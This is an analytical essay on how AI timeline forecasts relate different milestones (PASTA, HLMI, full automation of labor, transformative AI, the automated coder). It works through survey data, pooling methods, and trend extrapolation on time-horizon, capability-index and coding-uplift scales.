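The inequality holds whether a forecaster thinks B will follow PASTA by a week or by forty years. For example, if a survey respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, their median for PASTA can be no later than 2060. If each forecaster's probability for PASTA is at least as high as their probability for B, the same is true of any weighted average, provided both averages use the same weights.

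However, the bound only limits how late the median for PASTA can be. A median of 2060 for HLMI is compatible with a median of 2059 or 2030 for PASTA. Someone who gives PASTA a 5% chance by 2060 disagrees with the surveyed researchers, but we can't tell from the survey's HLMI figures whether someone who gives it a 90% chance by 2040 also disagrees with them.

Karnofsky's conclusion is stronger than this bound. He wrote "about 50%" by 2060 rather than "at least 50%", which is reasonable only if the underestimate is small. His conclusion therefore depends on the size of the gap, which the bound was supposed to make unnecessary to estimate. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Grilo and Holm (2022) objected that Karnofsky had never justified treating the gap as small. They mostly agreed with him about the direction of the error, but pointed out that the error could be a major issue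 if PASTA came significantly earlier than the other milestones.

In the survey row, the probability rises by 30 percentage points between 2036 and 2060, or about 1.25 points a year. If PASTA comes five years before HLMI, the estimate of about 50% for 2060 is about six points too low, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. If PASTA comes 15 years before HLMI, the estimate is about 19 points too low and should be nearer 70%.

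The rule fails if B can arrive without PASTA. It is safest for HLMI, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do all the tasks in research. The survey's answers are conditional on science continuing without major disruption, so they give a bound for PASTA only under that condition.

Davidson's AGI is less certain to bring PASTA, since it covers only cognitive tasks. Science also needs people to handle samples and to build and repair equipment. If PASTA has to automate that work too, AGI might come before it. Grilo and Holm noticed that Davidson's definition puts less emphasis on physical machines, but still thought that AGI would bring PASTA.

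Biological anchors fit the rule worst. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a human overall, with gaps in some areas and superhuman ability in others. Such a model might raise growth to 20% by doing ordinary office work and still be unable to do some necessary part of research. The method also estimates the probability that training is affordable, and a model that somebody could afford to train may not exist yet. Karnofsky writes in his summary of the method, also called *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that readers can "roughly" take this number as the probability that TAI has been developed. But if a shortage of data held developers back for ten years, the probability of affordability would be too high for PASTA, and Karnofsky's lower bound would be wrong.

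### Grilo and Holm's two ways of pooling

Grilo and Holm also tested whether Karnofsky's conclusion followed from his sources. They fitted a log-normal curve to each of the three sources that gave probabilities by date, using that source's figures for 2036 and 2100. They then combined the three curves in two ways.

| Curve | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, fitted | 25% | 41% | 69% |
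| Biological anchors, fitted | 18% | 40% | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors, fitted | 8% | 11% | 18% |
| Pooled by inverse variance | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| Average of the curves | 19% | 39% | 74% |

Pooling by inverse variance gives more weight to narrower distributions. If source *i* has mean *m*ᵢ and standard deviation *s*ᵢ, on a logarithmic scale in this case, then

pooled mean = Σ(*m*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ²) / Σ(1/*s*ᵢ²)

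pooled variance = 1 / Σ(1/*s*ᵢ²)

This is the right way to combine independent measurements of one quantity. If three people weigh the same stone on different scales, their errors partly cancel, and the combined result is more precise than the best single reading. When applied to the reports, the formula produces a curve narrower than any of the three. This is why the pooled figure for 2036 is 8%, as low as the lowest of the three sources, even though the survey and biological anchors give 25% and 18% and together have 95% of the weight.

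The three reports were about different milestones: HLMI, affordable training for TAI, and AGI. They were not independent, since Davidson used Cotra's forecasts of computing costs. Davidson's distribution is wide because he deliberately left out most of what people know about AI, and a wide distribution in this field is not a sign of a poor method.

Averaging the curves avoids the false precision. Grilo and Holm used the same weights, 30% for the survey, 65% for biological anchors and 5% for the semi-informative priors, and applied them to the probabilities for each year:

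0.30 × 41% + 0.65 × 40% + 0.05 × 11% ≈ 39%

This amounts to assuming that one of the three forecasts is right, without knowing which. It still treats the three milestones as the same milestone, as Epoch AI's average did.

Both results for 2060 are well below Karnofsky's 50%, but much of the difference comes from the fitted curves. Grilo and Holm read the survey as giving 49% by 2060 and biological anchors as giving 50% by 2050, but their curves give 41% and 40% for 2060. The published numbers match a calculation that uses the logarithm of the calendar year, such as 2036, instead of the logarithm of the number of years until the milestone arrives. The logarithm of the calendar year is almost a straight line over a century, so the resulting distribution is nearly a symmetrical bell curve. As a result, the survey's curve gives a chance of more than one in six that HLMI arrived before 2022.

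Measuring the wait from 2022 and fitting the same two points gives 50%, 54% and 13% for 2060, much closer to the sources' own figures. With the weights unchanged, the average is 51% and the inverse-variance result is about 43%. Karnofsky's "about 50%" is therefore a fair average of his sources if Davidson's priors get little weight. Grilo and Holm also judged it reasonable, but warned that their curves were less accurate for 2060 than for years near 2036 or 2100. They asked Karnofsky to state his weights and define TAI more exactly.

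### Cotra's lower bar in 2022

In 2022 Cotra published new personal forecasts. Her median for TAI moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability of TAI by 2036 rose to about 35%. She gave her previous probability as 15%, slightly below the report's 18%.

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering work would be enough, because that would speed up AI progress many times over and soon lead to AI that could automate science.

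The change between the reports is partly a new definition and partly a new belief about the pace of progress. Cotra's simplified example helps separate the two. Suppose human researchers would need ten years from some starting year to build an AI scientist, but only one year if they had an AI research assistant that made them ten times as fast from the start. A forecaster who comes to expect this speed-up should move the date for the AI scientist nine years earlier. Counting the research assistant itself as TAI moves the forecast one more year, so nine of the ten years come from the belief and one from the definition. With a weaker speed-up, the definition would account for more of the change.

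Two of Cotra's other reasons depend partly on the lower bar. She had thought that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would make training expensive. She dropped that requirement for the first transformative models because AI research seemed possible without it. She also gave more weight to the idea that a language model scaled up to roughly brain size might be enough.

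The remaining reasons are closer to ordinary evidence. Deep learning had not stalled, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. The 2020 report assumed that computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years and that algorithms improved at a similar rate. Together, these trends would make up a tenfold difference in about four years, or sooner if spending on training was also rising, so this correction could account for up to four of the ten years. Cotra gave no breakdown of the rest, and because the reasons interact, there may not be a unique one.

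Cotra also expressed the change for 2036 as a ratio of odds:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

She took this to mean that what she had learned since 2020 was three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. This interpretation is correct only if "TAI" means the same thing in both forecasts. If the definition changed, some of the factor of three reflects that change.

The new bar also reverses Karnofsky's rule. PASTA would include AI research, but AI that automates machine-learning research may be unable to automate biology or chemistry, so its arrival doesn't imply PASTA. Cotra's 2022 probabilities are therefore closer to upper bounds for PASTA than to lower bounds, though the difference would be small if she is right about the speed-up.

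### Verdicts from 2025 and 2026

Scott Alexander returned to the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finding its premises impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. Karnofsky had earlier defended the method as a way to bound AI timelines rather than pinpoint them, but the bounds have not held up well either. In 2020, the earliest median that Cotra considered plausible was about 2040, which became her own median two years later.

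Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Open Philanthropy on AI risk, makes the harsher charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the organisation reached its thirty-year median by bad reasoning and then let it guide funding. One commenter accepts that the forecast was too long, mainly because Cotra had left out how AI would speed up AI research before TAI arrived. Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff added this effect, which is also the mechanism behind Cotra's lower bar. The commenter still considers the approach flawed but better than any other that people have tried.

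Alexander and Yudkowsky both discuss Cotra's date as a date for AGI, but she was forecasting TAI, and her model estimated when training it would become affordable. Growth statistics can't settle whether her forecast was wrong, because her definition of TAI concerns what would happen if people used the AI wherever it was profitable. TAI could therefore exist while the world economy grew at 3%. The description of her forecast as "twenty years too late" compares it with newer forecasts.

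That comparison is fairer if the forecast for TED-AI is treated as a lower bound on the chance of TAI. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. TED-AI could do nearly all remote work, much like the virtual human that Cotra considered sufficient for TAI. If it also costs no more than the workers it replaces, which its definition doesn't require, anyone who shares their view should give TAI at least as high a chance by the same date. Cotra's report gave TAI an 18% chance by 2036.

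## Asking the same people about two milestones

A lower bound leaves the size of the gap unknown, and so does subtracting one person's date from another's. Suppose Ann expects milestone A in 2032 and Ben expects milestone B in 2045. The 13 years between their dates have two parts:

Ben's B − Ann's A = (Ann's B − Ann's A) + (Ben's B − Ann's B)

The first bracket is the gap Ann expects between the two milestones, and the second is her disagreement with Ben. If Ann expects B in 2035, only three of the 13 years come from the gap. Asking the same people about both milestones removes the second bracket.

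What remains is the difference between two medians, which can be far from the median gap. Suppose a forecaster considers three cases equally likely:

| Case | A arrives | B arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
| 2 | 2035 | 2037 | 2 years |
| 3 | 2045 | 2047 | 2 years |
| **Median** | **2035** | **2047** | **2 years** |

The medians are 12 years apart, but the median gap is two years. A second forecaster might pair the same six dates in order, 2030 with 2037, 2035 with 2047 and 2045 with 2050. The median gap would then be seven years, but both forecasters would give the same answers to "when will A arrive?" and "when will B arrive?". To tell them apart, one has to ask for the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each combination of dates. The average gap is eight years in both examples, because it equals the difference between the average dates. However,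 averages are of little use for AI milestones, since anyone who thinks a milestone may never arrive has no finite average date for it.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same forecasters about both capability and growth. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, although far fewer answered each AI question. They worked in teams for four months, explained their reasoning in writing and could revise their answers until the end of October 2022. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be scored yet, so for those the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

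The capability milestone was the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. The growth milestone was a year in which world output exceeds 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak means that a rebound from a slump doesn't count. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these median probabilities:

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
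|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2.75% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 19% |
| AI experts (five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% | 25% |

These figures limit how likely growth can be once AGI exists:

P(growth by 2100 | AGI by 2100) ≤ P(growth by 2100) / P(AGI by 2100)

If we treat each group's medians as one person's probabilities, the limit is 2.75/74.8, or about 4%, for the superforecasters, about 22% for all experts and about 29% for the AI experts. The superforecasters therefore thought that even if Bostrom affirmed AGI this century, growth above 15% would almost certainly not follow before 2100. Adding a few years, or even a few decades, to their AGI forecast would not turn it into a growth forecast.

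After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 59 experts filled in a follow-up survey, without rewards or discussion. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. It also asked twice about growth above 15%, by 2070 under the name "transformative AI" and by 2100 as a plain question about output.

| Group | AGI by 2070 | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
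|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The superforecasters' upper limit on the chance of growth given AGI rises from 4% to 3.8/13, or about 29%. The growth threshold is the same, and so are many of the forecasters. The main change is the definition of AGI, which they evidently thought much harder to meet than Bostrom's affirmation, since they gave it a 13% chance by 2070 but had given Bostrom's affirmation 20.5% by 2050. A conversion factor taken from one definition of AGI would be badly wrong for the other.

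The last two columns are also inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has happened by 2100. If every respondent had been consistent, the medians would have been too. Hadshar found a similar inconsistency over AGI. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Differences between paired answers can therefore come from the wording as well as from beliefs about the milestones.

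### All tasks and all occupations

The largest example of this problem is in the AI Impacts surveys. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone with a findable address who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The researchers asked a random 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and a random 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). Because the groups were chosen at random, they should hold much the same views on average, but comparing their forecasts still doesn't show the gap that any individual expects between the two milestones.

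| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 forecast for FAOL, 122 years away, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

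The respondents put FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI, although the definitions suggest almost no gap. The main difference is that HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation. If occupations consist of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues did not know why, but suggested several explanations. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference in wording can hardly explain most of the gap. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but FAOL less than 20%. For disruption alone to account for that, they would have to think it was more than 60% likely to prevent full automation by then.

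The questions that came first may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs. Somebody who has just thought about the hardest case may give a later date than somebody asked about "every task" in the abstract. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or have forecast when employers would adopt the machines despite the instruction to think about feasibility. If they forecast adoption, the two questions do concern different milestones, and part of the 69-year difference is a real gap between capability and adoption.

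No single interval would convert one forecast into the other. The 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are ten years apart, but the 80% dates are more than seven centuries apart.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated the two questions as ways of asking about the same event. He pooled the answers, drawing repeatedly from the smaller set of FAOL answers so that both questions had equal weight. He then took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year, whereas the earlier analysis had taken the mean.

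| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the earlier method gives 2110 for FAOL, close to the published 2116.)

The pooled forecast reaches 80% before either of the separate ones. Pooling with means could not do that, because the mean of two probabilities below 80% is also below 80%. The early date must come mainly from using medians, which ignore how extreme the outliers are. For FAOL, opinions about 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so the median respondent may represent neither. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

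He also replaced the curves fitted to each respondent's answers. Each person had given three points, and the gamma distribution used earlier can match only two. The earlier fit minimised the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the fitted probability *q*, which treats an error of ten percentage points alike everywhere. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and received a curve showing 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of about 5,000 to 1. Adamczewski argued for using the log loss instead:

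loss = −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

This penalises such errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He finally used flexible curves that pass through all three points. More than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor, but replacing them barely changed the combined forecast. The choice of distribution can greatly affect one person's forecast but have very little effect on a large group's combined forecast.

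The difference between HLMI and FAOL doesn't come from the curves either. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The mean answer for FAOL was about 784,000 years, because the researchers recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years.

Adamczewski favored pooling the two questions partly because he worried that readers would otherwise pick the date they liked. Of seven papers he found that cited either result, six gave only HLMI and none gave only FAOL. He also pointed out that the original analysis already averages over another large wording effect. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. But those two formats ask about the same milestone, whereas pooling HLMI with FAOL assumes that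 the gap between two milestones is zero. If some respondents took FAOL to include adoption, the pooled date of 2073 is a forecast for neither milestone.

### Three forecasters, two dates each

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, chose two clearly different milestones. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue published on LessWrong in November 2023, each drew one distribution for the year when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs and another for the year when energy use would be a thousand times higher. For remote jobs, Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

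The energy milestone also depends on how fast AI could build power plants and factories. A thousandfold rise in energy use is about ten doublings, so it takes ten years if energy use doubles every year and about 26 years if it grows by 30% a year. Two people who agree on when AI will match remote workers could therefore still be decades apart on energy. Because each forecaster gave both dates, a reader can separate disagreement about the speed of construction from disagreement about remote work.

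### Asking about the gap itself

A more direct method is to ask how long B will take once A has arrived. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then how likely superintelligence was within two years and within 30 years of that point. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for 30 years. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, and the most enthusiastic participants were researchers working on general intelligence, who might be inclined to expect it early.

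Grace and colleagues asked similar questions in all three of their surveys, starting from their more demanding definition of HLMI:

| Event after HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

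Answers like these are points on the cumulative distribution of the gap, so they can be used directly in the first section's formula for P(B by *t*), provided the gap doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. The surveys provide a weak test of that condition. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers about the gap did not change. If respondents associated early arrival with fast progress afterwards, the gap should have shortened. However, medians of round numbers such as 10% and 20% could hide a small change, and people may answer the two questions without connecting them.

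Metaculus has also asked about the gap between the arrival of AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in every previous year. Grilo and Holm reported that the crowd's forecast on 25 June 2022 was one month. They took this as support for Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which uses growth of 20–30% a year, but added that they were "wary of inverse causation".

Their worry can be read as a concern about circularity. The forecast supports a link between AGI and growth only if the crowd reached it independently. If forecasters had already learned to think of AGI as the technology that makes growth explode, they would put the two events close together for that reason, and their agreement with Cotra would show that her way of defining the subject had spread.

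A gap of one month is also hard to take literally. Output is measured over a whole year, so if the year of 25% growth ended a month after AGI arrived, most of that growth would have come before AGI. A forecaster might expect weaker systems to transform the economy first, but then AGI would not be the cause of the growth.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same group about AI capabilities and their effects over several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

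In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

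These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so their probabilities have to be multiplied by 0.8, the forecast chance of that happening, before they can be compared with unconditional forecasts. This gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a conditional median of 2047.

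The milestone is also reached only when panellists agree, which could be some time after the system appears. Such questions are easy to misread. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that an earlier question was about the share of panellists who would endorse a scenario, which is not the probability of the scenario, and the institute revised its report.

The same survey asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. The experts' median was 2030, 20 years before their conditional median for AGI. The superforecasters' medians were 2028 and 2047, 19 years apart. While the survey was still open, METR measured a time horizon of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year. The panel forecast each milestone separately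 and gave no joint distribution, so we can't tell whether its date for AGI should also move if eight-hour tasks arrive sooner than expected.

The panel's answers about AI's effect on society suggest that the gap between capability and impact may be negative, with the impact coming first. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 derived earlier. An average isn't strictly comparable with a figure derived from medians, but many experts seem to think that AI could have such an effect without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

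### Forecasts conditional on capability

Researchers can get closer to the joint distribution by describing a level of capability and asking what would follow from it. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters, who forecast the effects on society if AI progress became three times as fast. METR defined the acceleration in terms of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It used unprecedented rises and falls in world energy use as signs of rapid growth or instability. Despite this careful definition of the acceleration, some participants' explanations suggested that they had understood it differently.

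*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on a larger scale. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name (2026), 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026. Each respondent gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, although firms may not yet be using it.

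A respondent's overall growth forecast should then be

growth = Σ P(scenario) × growth in that scenario

Two people can disagree about growth because they give the scenarios different probabilities or because they expect different growth in the same scenario. Karger and colleagues found that the second kind of disagreement explains most of the spread in experts' long-run forecasts. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* lists the economists' median growth forecasts for the rapid scenario as 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, and the AI experts' as 3.7% and 5.3%. A person's date for advanced AI is therefore a poor guide to the growth they expect, and a bridging assumption taken from one forecaster may not suit another.

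LEAP asked about growth in the same way in June and July 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. They also give a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. The panel was told to assume very capable AI two decades before 2050, yet its growth forecasts are far below those of the Metaculus crowd, which puts a 25% jump in output one month after AGI.

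Both sets of growth questions set the capability's arrival at 2030, so the answers show what respondents expect in 2050 if rapid progress happens on that schedule. AI that reached the same level in 2040 would have had only ten years to affect the economy by 2050, and there might be far more computing power to run it by the time it arrived. To convert a distribution of AI arrival dates into a growth forecast, researchers would have to repeat the questions for several arrival years.

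## Placing milestones on one scale of capability

Survey respondents each decide how far apart two milestones are, usually without explaining why. Forecasters can make that judgment explicit by giving each milestone a threshold on one scale, such as the time horizon, and extending the trend to both.

Suppose the chosen measure is now *x* and doubles every *d* months. It will reach a threshold *θ* after

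wait = *d* × log₂(*θ* / *x*)

The gap between two milestones with thresholds *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ is the difference between their waits, in which *x* cancels out:

date shift = *d* × log₂(*θ*₂ / *θ*₁)

The second formula also gives how far a wrong threshold moves the date. If the doubling time is four months, a threshold set at twice the correct value makes the date four months too late, and one set at ten times the correct value makes it 13 months too late. An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling, so it matters more for distant milestones. When a threshold is ten doublings away, misjudging the doubling time by one month moves the date by ten months.

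On some scales, capability grows linearly instead of doubling at regular intervals. The date shift is then the difference between the thresholds divided by the yearly rate of progress.

All these formulas assume that the trend continues, and whether it does depends on what drives it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's total research computing and the time horizon of its AI agents have grown at nearly the same rate. In the paper's model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of computing power. If that is right and computing power starts to grow half as fast, a doubling time of four months becomes eight months, and every gap on the scale takes twice as long to cross.

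### Effective compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy uses effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. If a new algorithm trains an equally capable model with a third of the computation, the same computer provides three times as much effective compute.

Nobody can observe how much effective compute a future milestone will need. Cotra used the human brain as a guide, and the AI Futures Project estimates the requirement from other measures of progress. The definition of effective compute is also ambiguous because, as the AI Futures Project noted in August 2026, "equally capable" presupposes some measure of capability. An algorithm might save two-thirds of the computation by one measure and half by another, which would triple effective compute in the first case and double it in the second.

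The group's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default instead. Epoch AI calculates this index from many benchmarks, since a test that is hard enough for the strongest models tells us little about weak ones. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce all the known results under the formula

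expected score of *m* on *b* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The fit can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect the tests.

The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the current level at 161 and the growth rate at 15 points a year. At that rate, setting a milestone's threshold 15 points too high makes its forecast date one year too late.

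However, no score on the index marks the arrival of the automated coder (AC), so a forecaster has to get the threshold from another source. The index also becomes harder to measure as models approach perfect scores. Under the formula, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark takes as much added capability as going from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions could have a large effect on the index.

To connect the two scales, the AI Futures Project assumes that

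ECI = *a* + *b* × log(effective compute)

and chooses *a* and *b* to match the current level and growth rate. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds the same number of points. The group's model can therefore use either unit, but only if this relationship still holds at capability levels that no model has reached.

### Time horizon

A threshold in working time is easier to picture because engineers' projects last weeks or months. A forecaster can ask how long a project AI must be able to finish before a company could do without its engineers. But even one person's answer can change considerably. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon required for AC, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At a doubling time of four months, this change makes the forecast date for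 AC 4 × log₂(3) ≈ 6 months earlier.

Kokotajlo had also shortened the estimated doubling time in the same update, from 5.5 months to four. For a simplified comparison of the two changes, suppose the current horizon is three hours and a working year has 2,000 hours. A three-year threshold is then 11 doublings away, which takes 60 months at the old pace and 44 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one year reduces the wait to about 38 months, so the faster trend shortens the wait by more than twice as much as the lower threshold does. Kokotajlo's actual median for AC, which came from a model with a more complicated trend, moved by about a year and a half.

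The shape of the trend can matter even more. Doublings may get easier as tasks get longer, because somebody who can manage a project of several months needs few new skills to manage one of several years. If each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

*d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

When *r* is below 1, this total never exceeds *d* / (1 − *r*), however many doublings there are. If the first doubling takes four months and *r* is 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table gives the wait in months from a horizon of three hours.

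| Length of each doubling | One-year threshold | Three-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 25 | 27 |
| Always four months | 38 | 44 |
| 10% longer than the last | 58 | 74 |

Tripling the threshold adds two months if doublings keep getting shorter and 16 months if they keep getting longer. Nobody can tell from a few years of data which row is right. METR pointed out that changing just the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

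The AI Futures Project itself raises a more basic objection, that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to AC. A time horizon describes how often AI succeeds at a particular collection of tasks. An AI might complete 80% of year-long test projects but be unable to work out what a customer needs or keep a large codebase in order. If a company would still need its engineers for that work, using longer test projects would not produce a threshold for AC.

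In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt used the scale only as far as month-long tasks. Assuming a doubling time of 170 days, Greenblatt expected AI to complete these tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Greenblatt thought that beyond that point time horizons would no longer have a clear interpretation, and that good benchmarks for measuring them probably wouldn't exist. Greenblatt instead estimated the interval from month-long tasks to the full automation of research engineering, with a median of about two years. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that accelerating doublings would halve the average doubling time before AI reached month-long tasks, whereas Greenblatt gave only 10–15% and also expected a longer interval afterwards.

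The first part of this forecast now looks too slow. Reaching a one-month horizon after four years at 170 days per doubling implies a starting horizon of about 26 minutes, if a month has 167 working hours. At that pace, the horizon would have reached three hours in late 2026, but METR measured slightly more than that in the spring. The two-year interval has not yet been tested.

### Coding uplift

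The AI Futures Project now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates the quantity (uplift − 1), the extra speed. If the current uplift is *U* and AC requires *U*\*, then

wait = *d* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028. The table shows how the result changes when one input changes.

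| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |

The threshold matters much less than the estimate of today's uplift. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the wait, but plausible values for today's uplift produce waits ranging from 13 to 44 months. When uplift is close to 1, a small change in its measured value greatly changes the extra speed. An uplift of 1.2 is only 15% higher than one of 1.04, but the extra speed is five times as large.

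All the values in the first column have some support. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise that also reflects Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

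The doubling time comes mainly from the Anthropic surveys. Uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later. The extra speed therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the AI Futures Project instead used the date when the trend would have reached the same capability. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

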